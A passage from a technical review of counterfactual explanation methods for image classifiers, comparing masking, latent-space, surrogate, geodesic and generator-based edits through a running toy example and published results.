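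3. averages the gradient with those of earlier steps and divides it by the size of the first one;
4. uses the result to guide the filling.

Sobieski and colleagues use a generative model trained on the same images as the classifier. They avoid Stable Diffusion because it was trained on billions of images and might add features that are absent from the classifier's training data.

People can draw the region to edit by hand, name an object for a segmentation model to outline, or let the method choose. To choose automatically, the method makes a heat map of the pixels that support the classifier's current prediction. It then adds up the values within small square cells, because the highest-scoring pixels on their own are scattered across the image. It keeps the cells with the highest totals, up to 10% of the image in the best setting.

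### Regions that move during the edit

*MaskDiME* uses the size of the classifier's gradient to recompute the editable region at every denoising step. Only the top 5% of pixels for smiles, or the top 10% for other tasks, may change in the noisy image. A smaller mask, usually half that size, determines which parts of the clean estimate are altered in the version the classifier receives. The gradient weakens as the edit succeeds, and the smaller mask keeps the guidance on the pixels where the gradient is still strong.

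With strong guidance and no mask, nearly all the smile edits flipped the classifier's answer, but they changed 5.71 facial attributes on average. A fixed mask lowered this to 2.98 and the moving masks to 2.78. The Fréchet distance fell from 15.94 without a mask to 4.21 with the fixed mask and 0.71 with the moving masks. Part of that fall is automatic, because masks leave pixels unchanged and this lowers the uncorrected distance used here.

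The quality of a gradient-based mask depends on the quality of the gradient. In the running example, the average gradient per value is twice as large around the mouth as elsewhere, so the mask covers the mouth. If the speckle's weight were above about 6, the two averages would be equal and the mouth would no longer stand out. *MaskDiME* reports that noisy gradients can misplace the masks on ImageNet.

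*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in the compressed space of an autoencoder, where decoding alone can alter the background. Its generator uses flow matching, in which a network predicts the direction from a noisy state towards a clean image. At each of 20 steps along this path, CLEAR finds the area that most supports the target class and applies the classifier's guidance only to the largest connected piece of it. If that guidance opposes the generator's direction, CLEAR weakens the opposing part in proportion to the conflict. Finally, it copies the original pixels back outside the region.

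All of these parts contributed to its smile edits. Fixing the region at the start lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 93.7%, and removing the whole opposing part of the push lowered it to 95.6%. Without the copied pixels, the background changed slightly and the Fréchet distance rose from 2.18 to 3.52.

The table gives each method's flip rate and corrected Fréchet distance (lower is better).

| Task | Sobieski and colleagues | *MaskDiME* | Zeng and colleagues |
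|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, larger portraits | 98.9%, 20.0 | 99.4%, 18.1 | 99.6%, 17.4 |
| Age, larger portraits | 99.4%, 27.3 | 99.6%, 19.4 | 100%, 19.0 |
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 94.7%, 16.2 | 99.7%, 39.7 | 99.9%, 31.3 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 100%, 26.6 | 100%, 46.3 | 100%, 35.5 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 100%, 40.0 | 100%, 50.1 | 100%, 42.1 |

CLEAR runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. In the animal results, CLEAR starts from the top 30% of pixels, whereas RCSB may change only 10% of the image, so their realism isn't directly comparable.

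### A region that is enough

If an edit changes only one region of an image and the model's answer flips, the change in that region was enough to cause the flip, given the rest of the image. If the edit is unrestricted, further tests are needed to show that changing any one region would have been enough.

Editing one region of an image can be sufficient to change a classifier's prediction without being necessary. Sobieski and colleagues changed a prediction from cat to tiger by editing either the paws alone or the snout alone. In a picture of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini was enough to change the prediction.

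The choice of region can also hide what the classifier uses. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed from their edits that a smile classifier also responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. When they checked this with new photographs, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones "smiling", and red make-up raised its confidence. Someone who had confined the edits to the mouth would have missed this. Choosing the region automatically from the classifier's current prediction would miss a watermark shortcut, as the heat map of Luu and colleagues does. A person who suspects such a shortcut can instead mark the corner where the watermark would be by hand.

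Sobieski and colleagues also paired the animal photographs at random with irregular masks covering 10% to 20% of the image, and edits within these regions still flipped 87.6% to 96.9% of the classifier's answers. They take this as evidence of the method's versatility, but it also makes a successful flip less informative, since almost any region of that size is enough. The classifier may accept stripes or fur wherever the method draws them, or some of the flips may come from patterns that nobody would notice. The corrected Fréchet distances were better than for the automatically chosen regions, and Sobieski and colleagues suggest that the method often left large parts of the random regions unchanged, which would fit either explanation of the flips.

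### Patterns that fit inside the mask

Sobieski and colleagues write that if the edit is confined to the feathers, one can be certain that the classifier's new answer depends on the modified feathers. They are right about the location, but the edit may have added an adversarial pattern to the feathers as well as a new colour.

The running example shows how much a mask restrains such a pattern. Suppose the region covers only blank wall, so only the speckle can raise the score. With a full smile still at 50 levels per value, each value in the region has to change by the following amount.

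| Region | Speckle weight 3 | Speckle weight 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 2.8 levels | 0.3 levels |
| 30% | 9 levels | 0.9 levels |
| 10% | 28 levels | 2.8 levels |
| 5% | 55 levels | 5.5 levels |

With a weight of 3, a tight mask turns the invisible pattern into obvious static, so the viewer can at least see that something is wrong. With a weight of 30, the pattern is still faint when the mask covers 10% of the image. A mask makes such a pattern easier to see but doesn't prevent the search from using it. RCSB, MaskDiME and CLEAR rely on the generative model to prevent that.

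Shrinking the region further lowers the flip rate. When Zeng and colleagues reduced CLEAR's region for smiles from 5% to 3% of the pixels, the rate fell from 99.6% to 88.0%. They also point out that leaving the background untouched doesn't prove that the method chose the right region.

### Features that have no single place

Like the sparsity penalties that Goldwasser and Hooker criticise, a mask rules out a simple change of lighting. Suppose a classifier responds to the average brightness of a picture, and its answer flips when that average falls by 10 levels. An edit confined to a tenth of the picture has to darken that region by 100 levels to flip the answer. A viewer may take the dark blotch for a shadow or an object, although dimmer light across the whole picture would have had the same effect on the classifier.

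Age is a less extreme case. Its signs cover more of the face than a smile does, so CLEAR lets 12% of the pixels change for age and 5% for smiles. Someone has to choose these percentages before the search begins by guessing how much of the image the relevant feature covers. If the guess is too low, the edit may fail or squeeze a broad change into a small area. A larger area leaves room for the whole feature but also allows unrelated changes.

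## Adversarial directions among realistic images

Masks, denoisers and robust helpers are all meant to keep the speckle out of an edit. That is enough in the running example because the score rises steadily as the smile widens, so without the speckle only a real smile can flip the answer. A real classifier's score may change much less steadily, even in response to changes that occur in real portraits.

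To see what can go wrong, leave out the speckle and measure the smile from the unsmiling portrait, so that u = 0 is the portrait as it stands and u = 1 is the full smile. Suppose the score is

s = u − 1 + 1.2·sin(20u)

On average the score still rises by 1 per unit of smile, but it also oscillates with a period of 0.31 units. It starts at −1 and first reaches zero at u = 0.046. If a full smile changes the values around the mouth by 50 brightness levels, this edit changes them by about 2, which nobody would notice. At u = 0.12 the classification is "not smiling" again, and at u = 0.2 the score is −1.7, lower than at the start.

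The edited portrait is as realistic as the original. A denoiser is unlikely to remove the edit, because smiles vary much more than this between portraits. A mask that limits changes to the area around the mouth would also allow the edit.

### Realistic images that fool a classifier

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call such images on-manifold adversarial examples. If y is the label of the original image, an altered image x̃ is one when

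f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

where p is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier changes its answer although the old label is still the most probable one. By this definition, the attack on the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't produce adversarial examples, because shifting all the weak features makes the other class more probable. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to the toy model themselves. The watermark and ripple edits both meet the definition, but the ripple edit is a bad explanation because it is invisible and stops working if the smile widens slightly more.

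Checking whether an attack has left the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. They attacked the pixels directly, then looked for the nearest image that the fonts and transformations could produce. That image was almost always the original letter, which means the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

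They then attacked the numbers that generate the image instead of its pixels:

maximise over ζ: loss(f(dec(enc(x) + ζ)), y), provided that no component of ζ exceeds 0.3 in size

The encoder, enc, turns an image into a short list of numbers called its latent code, and the decoder, dec, turns a code back into an image. For the letters, dec is the known transformation. For handwritten characters, clothing and celebrity portraits, each class has its own trained encoder and decoder, so that a changed code should still give an image of the same class.

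This attack also fooled the classifiers, though much less easily than the pixel attack. Some edits removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the portraits were not very realistic because the decoders weren't good enough. The evidence is therefore strong for letters and simple pictures but weak for photographs.

Stutz and colleagues consider these images ordinary generalisation errors. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often, while the success of pixel attacks hardly changed. The ripple fits this account. In the running example, where real portraits centre on u = 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the ripple changes the classifier's answer for about a quarter of them, which would show up as test error. But a low test error doesn't rule out ripples near a particular photograph, because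 test error is an average over ordinary images, whereas a counterfactual search looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes.

### Searching in a generator's latent space

Latent codes are also a natural place to search for counterfactual images. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, encode the photograph as z = g⁻¹(x), where g is a generative model that turns codes into images, and then repeat

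z ← z + λ · ∇_z f_t(g(z))

until f_t, the classifier's probability for the target class, passes a chosen threshold. There is no penalty on distance.

The effect on the image follows from the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian of g, which here relates changes in the code to changes in the pixels. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f_t, and a small change Δz in the code moves the image by J·Δz. One step therefore moves the image by approximately

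Δx = λ · J Jᵀ ∇f_t(x)

In the running example with the speckle but not the ripple, suppose the codes follow a standard normal distribution. The generator must then scale one component of the code by 1 to produce the variation in smiles and another by 0.01 to produce the speckle. J Jᵀ multiplies changes along u by 1 and changes along v by 0.0001, which turns the raw gradient (1, 3) into (1, 0.0003). The step that raises the score by 1 is (0.999, 0.0003). Measuring changes in standard deviations gave the same step in the earlier table, but that required someone to know the standard deviations, which the generator has learned here.

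Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the suppression holds more generally, under these conditions:

- The realistic images fill a thin layer around a low-dimensional manifold, with a small thickness δ in every off-manifold direction.
- The generator is a diffeomorphism, meaning that it pairs codes and images one to one and is smooth in both directions.
- Training has succeeded, so that the generator produces the images in this layer and almost nothing else.

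Multiplying by J Jᵀ then shrinks the parts of the gradient that point out of the layer. In the Gaussian example, each part is multiplied by the square of the standard deviation in its direction, so halving the speckle's range cuts its contribution to the step to a quarter.

Normalizing flows, networks that are invertible by design, are diffeomorphisms however they are trained. But each layer has to be as large as the image, so flows need a lot of memory. For larger pictures, Dombrowski and colleagues use autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators learn to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Both have a weaker guarantee of being diffeomorphisms. An autoencoder is invertible on realistic images only if its training was perfect and its code has exactly as many components as the manifold has dimensions. Even a perfectly trained GAN may have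 no unique code for a given photograph, and finding an approximate one takes a separate search.

In an example from CelebA, a direct pixel search and a latent search each raised a classifier's probability that a person was blond to about 0.99. The pixel search added what looked like noise, while the latent search made a visible, meaningful change. Pixel distances to the training images did not distinguish the two kinds of edit, but distances between latent codes did, because the adversarial examples were farther from the training images.

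The guarantee covers only changes that leave the manifold, so it doesn't protect against the ripple. At u = 0 the rippling score rises 25 times as fast as the smooth one, and J Jᵀ does not change that slope. A search that stops when the answer flips would stop at u = 0.046, where the edit is still invisible. Requiring a probability of 0.99 would take the search past the early ripples. But if the probability is the usual logistic function of s, the smile would have to reach about 4.5, which is more than three standard deviations beyond the average portrait and would look like a caricature.

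### Where latent steps can still go wrong

Zaher and colleagues argue that these latent searches can also leave the manifold. A generator bends and stretches its latent space, so a straight line through the codes may pass through images that it renders badly. When they tested the method, one edit stretched a face and distorted the area under the chin, and another gave a leaf an unnatural point.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Zaher and colleagues tested the method with StyleGAN generators, which are not invertible flows, so the strongest guarantee didn't apply. J Jᵀ also describes the direction of a small step and doesn't limit how far many steps can go. Without a distance penalty, the search can reach codes unlike any used to train the generator. Their other objection, that a series of local steps can end in a realistic but adversarial region, applies even to a perfect flow, as the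 ripple shows.

One proposed correction, by Pegios and colleagues, accounts for the bending by multiplying the latent gradient by (JᵀJ)⁻¹. The image then moves along

J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f_t(x)

which is the part of the raw gradient that the generator can draw at all. If it can't draw any speckle, the running example's gradient becomes (1, 0). But if it can draw the speckle even faintly, the correction restores it to full strength and returns (1, 3). Measured in pixels, the correction removes the very distortion that had suppressed the speckle.

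### Following a smoother copy of the classifier

A search could avoid the ripple by using the score's average over nearby smiles instead of its value at a single point. If the average runs over a bell curve of width w, then

average score = u − 1 + 1.2 · e^(−(20w)²/2) · sin(20u)

The straight part is unchanged, while the ripple shrinks quickly as w grows.

| Width of the average | Height of the ripple | First smile to reach zero |
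|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | about 1 |

Bender and colleagues use this idea in their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). Averaging a real classifier's gradient over a neighbourhood of every image would take too much computation, so they train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the target classifier but changes more gradually. The procedure is as follows:

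1. Train the surrogate to match the target classifier's outputs, including on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images, with softened labels. Build it with activation functions that have a smooth bend instead of a sharp corner.
2. Pass the current image through the same kind of denoising filter as in ACE, run the surrogate on the result, and use the surrogate's filtered gradient to move the image.
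3. If an earlier counterfactual of the same photograph already exists, block changes in the directions that it used.
4. Restore the original pixels wherever the edit is small, with the masking and repainting that ACE applies only at the end.
5. Run the original classifier. Stop if its answer has flipped by the required margin, and otherwise return to step 2.

The denoiser handles changes that leave the manifold, while erratic responses on the manifold are left to the surrogate. The surrogate can also provide a gradient where the original classifier's output is flat. On images of squares, SCE flipped only 2% of the answers without the surrogate, compared with 100% for the full method. This failure looks more like the search getting stuck than like it finding adversarial examples.

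How much the surrogate helps with ripples depends on which attribute they follow. Suppose the ripple follows the tilt of the head, h, instead of the smile, so that s = u − 1 + 1.2·sin(20h), and suppose real portraits vary in h as much as in u. At the start, the gradient along (u, h) is (1, 24). The search would tilt the head by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to see, and flip the answer without a smile. Averaging with width 0.2 changes the gradient to about (1, 0.008). A search along this gradient widens the smile until the original classifier flips at u = 0.84, and the tilt contributes only 16% of the rise in s.

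When the ripple lies along the smile, however, the surrogate and the original classifier both point towards a wider smile, so the search passes through the same portraits whichever one guides it. Step 5 tests those portraits on the original classifier, so the surrogate sets the direction of the edit but not its length. With small steps, SCE stops at 0.046 despite its smooth surrogate. Steps of 0.2 would jump over that narrow band and stop at 0.4, and a stricter margin would also lengthen the edit.

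### Noise, or something the classifier does

Bender and colleagues want explanations to follow a classifier's main variations and regard small local variations as spurious. That makes sense for someone who wants to know the classifier's general rule. For the rippling classifier, "a full smile flips the answer" summarizes the trend well.

The smoothed surrogate explains many individual decisions poorly, though. A portrait at u = 1.15 has a smoothed score of 0.15, so the surrogate labels it "smiling", but its original score is −0.87, so the original classifier labels it "not smiling". The person could get the original classifier to answer "smiling" by smiling either a little more or a little less. This behavior is odd, but it is how the classifier works, and the surrogate can't explain a "not smiling" answer that it doesn't give. In this example, smoothing removes variation in the score that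 decides the label of about a quarter of real portraits.

Users of SCE can look for such a gap by comparing the surrogate with the original classifier on unedited photographs. Frequent disagreement would mean that the smoothing has removed behaviour that matters in ordinary use. Close agreement would suggest that the surrogate follows the classifier's general rule, but the two could still respond differently near the photograph being explained.

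Training the surrogate on attacked images also means that, like any robust surrogate, it can't reveal how much the original classifier depends on invisible patterns. But SCE tests every edit on the original classifier, so it won't present an edit, such as a smile, that doesn't change that classifier's prediction.

### Paths measured by a robust network

Zaher and colleagues leave the target classifier unchanged and change how the search measures distance. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), searches for a path of images from the original to the counterfactual. A geodesic is a shortest path under a chosen measure of length, and PCG takes its measure from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that is separate from the target classifier.

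Let h_k(x) be the activations of the robust network's layer k on image x, and let J_k be their Jacobian with respect to the pixels. For a small change d to the image, the squared length is

dᵀ G d, with G = Σ_k (1/N_k) · J_kᵀ J_k

where N_k is the number of activations in layer k. Dividing by N_k stops the largest layer from dominating. In words, a change is long if it alters the robust network's activations a lot.

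PCG represents a path by latent codes z_0 to z_T, usually with T = 10, and gives it the energy

E = ½ · Σ_i Σ_k (T/N_k) · ‖h_k(g(z_{i+1})) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

summed over the layers k and the T steps of the path. Because the differences are squared, one large jump costs more than several small ones, and minimising E favours short paths that change gradually.

The search has two phases. In phase 1, z_0 is the code of the original photograph and z_T is the code of a real image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. PCG starts with a straight line between the two codes. It then keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the codes in between for 200 steps to lower E.

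In phase 2, the far end may move as well. For another 300 steps, PCG minimises

E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), y′)

The energy pulls the far end of the path towards the original, while the loss keeps it in the target class. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, PCG re-anchors the path. It finds the image on the path that is closest to the original and still classified as the target class, makes that image the new end, and adds new codes to restore the path's number of steps. The search therefore starts from a real member of the target class and moves towards the original photograph, whereas most searches start at the original and stop soon after crossing the decision boundary.

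When the weight λ grew on a schedule, 95% of the final images kept the target label, compared with only 37% when λ was fixed at 0.0001, because the energy then pulled many paths back. The choice of starting image matters less. To turn cats into dogs, Zaher and colleagues ran the search from 15 different dogs per cat, and the results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs do.

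### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on animal faces (AFHQ), human portraits (FFHQ) and healthy or diseased plant leaves (PlantVillage), with ordinary VGG-19 networks as the target classifiers. They compared it with four other latent searches. The first is the plain search of Dombrowski and colleagues, run on a StyleGAN generator. The second, REVISE, adds a pixel-distance penalty. The other two are corrected searches that follow Pegios and colleagues, one measuring changes in pixels and the other in the target classifier's last-layer features.

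The table gives the results for animals. The robust Fréchet distance uses an adversarially trained network instead of the usual one. The margin uses another robust network's features to compare an edit with its 16 nearest training images inside and outside the target class. It is positive if the images in the target class are closer on average.

| Method | Flip rate | Fréchet distance | Robust Fréchet distance | Margin |
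|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent search | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Corrected, pixels | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Corrected, classifier features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five methods flip nearly every answer, so the flip rate is almost no help in judging the quality of the edits. REVISE has the highest rate and the worst margin, as one would expect from adversarial examples. PCG clearly leads on the other measures, although another table in the paper lists the margin for its default setting as 0.42 instead of 0.74.

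Some of that lead comes from the choice of measures. PCG minimises distance in a robust network's features, and the two measures on which it leads most also use robust networks. Zaher and colleagues used a different network for the evaluation, so PCG can't fit those measures exactly, but adversarially trained networks may share many biases. The lead on the ordinary Fréchet distance is smaller but harder to attribute to this similarity. The comparison includes no diffusion methods, and Zaher and colleagues don't claim that PCG replaces them.

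They also ran the plain latent search on a robust classifier, which lowered the search's robust Fréchet distance from 39.7 to 16.6. PCG scored 9.4 on an ordinary classifier in the same test. Robust features therefore account for much of the improvement even without paths, but the plain search then explains the robust classifier instead of the ordinary one.

### What the robust measure makes cheap

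Zaher and colleagues' formula implies that changes in the directions that robust training suppresses take little energy, although they write that their measure assigns these changes high energy. The energy is low because such changes barely move the robust network's activations. Suppose the robust network has the single feature u + 0.003v, like the adversarially trained classifier in the running example. A full smile changes the feature by 1. A speckle of length 0.33, enough to flip the ordinary classifier, changes it by 0.001 and takes a millionth as much energy.

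Something else must then keep the speckle out of PCG's images, and it may be the generator. If the generator scales the speckle by 0.01, the loss pushes the speckle's code only 3% as hard as the smile's, and the speckle would have to grow by 33 standard deviations, which is unlikely within 300 small steps. Starting from a real image probably helps too, because the classifier usually has enough visible evidence for the target class without the speckle.

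The robust measure doesn't remove the ripple either. Suppose, leaving aside the adjustments between scans, that phase 1 ends with 11 portraits evenly spaced between u = 0 and u = 2. The closest portrait that the rippling classifier labels "smiling" is at 0.4, so re-anchoring moves the end there. The new portraits are 0.04 apart, and the next scan selects the one at 0.08. Another scan selects 0.048, almost exactly the first crossing. Each scan checks only the target classifier's output, so a finer path makes the invisible edit easier to find. In a photograph, many features change along the path at once and the result may be better, as the positive margins suggest, but the rule doesn't prevent the search from ending at an invisible edit.

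PCG smooths the path rather than the classifier, so it can hide an erratic response by stepping over it but doesn't average it away as SCE's surrogate does. The target classifier still influences which features survive. For example, the classifier that relies on a photo agency's watermark could have the score 0.2·u + 2·m − 1, where u is again −1 in the unsmiling portrait and m is now the watermark's strength from 0 to 1. If the starting image shows both a smile and a watermark, and the robust network counts a unit of each as equally long, the shortest edit that still flips the answer has 0.06 units of smile and 0.59 units of watermark. PCG would then expose the shortcut, as long as the generator can draw a watermark on an unsmiling portrait.

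## Making the edit without the classifier's gradient

Nearly every search described so far uses the gradient of the target classifier, or of a surrogate, to decide what to change, and then has to keep speckle out of the result. The opposite strategy starts from a change that people find meaningful, such as a wider smile. An image generator makes the change, and the classifier runs only afterward, to check whether its prediction flips.

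In the running example, suppose someone could set the smile directly and chose the widest one found in real portraits, about three standard deviations above the average. The score u + 3v would rise from −1 to 3 without any speckle. The edit would also jump over the ripple, because the rippling score is about 1.8 at that smile. But the edit is four times as large as it needs to be, so it shows that a wide smile is enough to flip the answer without showing how small a smile would be enough.

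### One direction at a time

Bender and colleagues built DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders) to make such edits to photographs. It relies on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. For ordinary photographs they use CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions and turns an image into a list z of 768 numbers. A dictionary is a set of directions v_1, v_2 and so on in the space of these lists. Ideally each direction corresponds to one property of a picture, and a coefficient c_k measures how much of property k the image has. An edit changes one coefficient to a new value c_k′:

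z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k) · v_k

The directions can come from labelled images, from the ways in which the lists vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder. For ImageNet, Bender and colleagues took a public dictionary of 6,144 directions that had nothing to do with the classifiers they wanted to explain. The procedure for one photograph is as follows:

1. Encode the photograph as z. Then work out which noise a diffusion model that takes z as an extra input would need in order to reproduce the photograph.
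2. Read off the coefficients.
3. Move one coefficient to the largest or smallest value it takes in a validation set of real images. A linear imitation of the target classifier determines which of the two.
4. Run the diffusion model again with the same noise but with z′ in place of z. The noise preserves much of what z leaves open, such as pose and layout, so the result should still be a version of the same photograph.
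5. Run the real classifier on the result. Also encode the result again, to check that coefficient k moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes both tests in the last step counts as a verified flip. The limit in step 3 replaces a fixed step size, which left some images almost unchanged and made others unrealistic. The limit keeps each coefficient within its normal range, but the edit can still produce a combination of coefficients that no real image has.

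To find which directions a classifier uses, DiDAE repeats this over a whole dataset and ranks the directions by their verified flips. It chooses candidates from the 6,144 directions using the linear imitation, which is fitted with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. It also skips any edit that would not flip the imitation's prediction. DiDAE therefore never tests a direction that the imitation misses.

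A test with a planted shortcut showed how much checking the decoded images matters. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The water jet ranked first. The imitation predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 occurred on the real classifier and 92 passed the second check. A direction with the automatic label "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 of them were verified.

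### Freight cars and railway tracks

The classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars had no planted shortcut. It is a single linear layer on top of DINOv3, a different foundation model from the one behind the dictionary. These photographs activate the "trains" direction most strongly, but that direction doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of car. Ranking by verified flips put "bin" first, and its edits changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Next came the railway tracks, with 40 verified flips, and then graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars.

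The paper's first author looked at the before-and-after pairs and marked the tracks as a shortcut. The repair adds the edited images to the training set with their original labels, so that a change to the tracks no longer coincides with a change of class, and then trains the classifier a little further. Average accuracy over four groups (each kind of car, with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

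That is about a fifth of the remaining error, but it rests on very few images. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 points, so a single photograph could account for the whole gain. The fireboats are better evidence. Their average rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, and most of the improvement came on images without a water jet, where the shortcut had done harm and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

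DiDAE is also fast, because each edit takes one calculation and one run of the diffusion model. On simple images of squares, it made 47.8 counterfactuals per second, about 2,400 times the rate of SCE, the search with a smoothed surrogate. On microscope images of tissue, it made 0.35 per second, which is 17 times as fast as SCE but slightly slower than FastDiME. These figures exclude the time spent training the generator, a step that SCE also needs.

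### Editing named objects

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers by adding, removing and replacing objects that people can name. For a street photograph that a classifier labels "stop", it compares the list of objects in the photograph with the lists for photographs labelled "move" and picks the closest match. It measures closeness using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a truck counts as a smaller change than replacing it with a tree. An assignment algorithm then finds the edits that turn one list into the other with the smallest total change.

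Stable Diffusion makes the edits one at a time, repainting only the area around the object, and V-CECE stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. To order the edits, V-CECE can have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that handles both text and images, choose the next one based on the current image. It can also order them by how often each one comes up across the whole dataset, or combine the two methods.

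Applying the whole set does not always flip the answer. With DenseNet, an ordinary image classifier, 11% to 15% of the attempts failed. Spanos and colleagues write that the flip is guaranteed, which is true for the lists, since the final list belongs to a real photograph with the target label. But the repainted picture is not that photograph.

They also showed the sequences of edited street scenes to 31 people, who marked the step at which "stop" should become "move" and judged whether the picture had serious visual errors.

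| Classifier | Edits until the classifier flips | Edits until people would switch | Pictures judged visually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |

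In one scene, a car blocks the road. Removing it was enough to change the decisions of people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DenseNet changed its decision only after six edits, which had also removed the pavement and a building and introduced a halo.

Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models, unlike the conventional classifiers, understand these scenes in terms compatible with people's. The results on street scenes fit this, but there are other explanations. Repainting errors build up, so a classifier that doesn't flip early is tested on worse and worse pictures, and after five edits it may be reacting to the halo. The Claude models also had instructions to pay attention to the semantics of each class, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped choose and place the edits it was then tested on.

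The gap also disappears on the other dataset, Visual Genome, which contains everyday scenes. There ResNet18, a conventional classifier, changed its prediction after about 2.5 edits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 to 3.0. So the result for street scenes probably doesn't hold for conventional classifiers in general.

Failed edits are informative here, though they rarely are in a gradient search. If someone removes the car cleanly and DenseNet still predicts "stop", the car was not the only reason for that prediction.

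### Generators that aim at a class

Other methods give the generator the target class, and the generator determines what to change. *LeapFactual* uses flow matching in the compressed space of an autoencoder. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), LeapFactual runs the flow backwards from the photograph towards noise under the original class, then forwards under the target class. It decodes the result, runs the classifier, and repeats the backward and forward passes as often as the dataset requires.

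CounterFlow turns an image of one class directly into an image of another, without the noise. It pairs each training image x_0 with the most similar image x_1 of the target class in a small batch and blends the two in random proportions. It then trains a network to predict the difference x_1 − x_0 from the blend and the two class names. To make a counterfactual, it starts from the original image and follows the network's predictions for 40 small steps. On CIFAR-10, all of its edits flipped the classifier's answer.

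CounterFlow needs no gradient at that stage, but it uses one during training. Its training objective includes the target classifier's loss on the partly transformed image, and the gradient of that loss passes through the classifier into the generator's weights. Without this term, only 68.9% of the edits flipped the classifier's answer. Training with this gradient could teach the generator to add invisible patterns that suit one classifier. When Sevellec and colleagues explained a robust classifier, the flip rate fell to 83.5%. They suggest that robust training had removed small non-robust directions that the classifier's loss can otherwise exploit. If they are right, some flips on the ordinary classifier may depend on those directions.

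In C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, one layer of the diffusion model predicts named attributes such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy image, and the rest of the network uses those predictions to remove the noise. A user edits the image by overriding a prediction, for example by setting "smiling" to 1. C-VCE still uses a classifier's gradient to determine which areas may change, but the attribute determines what appears there. About 98% of the smile edits flipped the classifier's answer.

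### Changes that the generator cannot make

When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, C-VCE changed the classifier's answer in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a version of DVCE that works in compressed space. The training portraits contain hardly any bearded women, so C-VCE's model left the faces almost unchanged. They consider this a strength of C-VCE, because the DVCE version added unconvincing beards.

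Beards and sex are correlated in the training portraits, so a picture of a bearded woman would show which of the two a classifier uses. If the edit fails to add a beard to a woman's portrait, the classifier's unchanged answer is not evidence that it ignores beards. DiDAE's second check should catch a failure like this, because the beard's coefficient would not have moved.

A dictionary can lack a direction for the feature a classifier uses. If a classifier used only the speckle, DiDAE, like LDCE, would find almost nothing that changes the classifier's answer, and users could easily take that as evidence that the classifier is sound. The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features, would probably appear just as sound. DiDAE would reveal the photo agency's watermark only if the dictionary had a direction for it and the decoder could draw it.

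Even when the direction exists, it may not capture the whole concept. Bender and colleagues also tried to repair a blond-hair classifier by deleting the shortcut's direction from the foundation model's output. This removed 22.6% of the remaining error, compared with 70.6% for training on edited images. They attribute the weaker result to foundation models spreading a concept over several redundant directions. If so, a failed edit along one of them doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the concept.

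### Edits that would flip almost any classifier

A generator that targets a class has a different weakness. If it turns the photograph into a typical member of that class, nearly every good classifier will change its prediction, whatever features it relies on. With the unsmiling portrait, for example, the classifier that uses the mouth and the one that uses the watermark would probably both change their predictions.

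| Edit | Mouth classifier, u + 3v | Watermark classifier, 0.2·u + 2·m − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1: not smiling | −1.2: not smiling |
| Smile only (u = 1) | 1: smiling | −0.8: not smiling |
| Watermark only | −1: not smiling | 0.8: smiling |
| Typical smiling portrait from the agency, with both | 1: smiling | 1.2: smiling |

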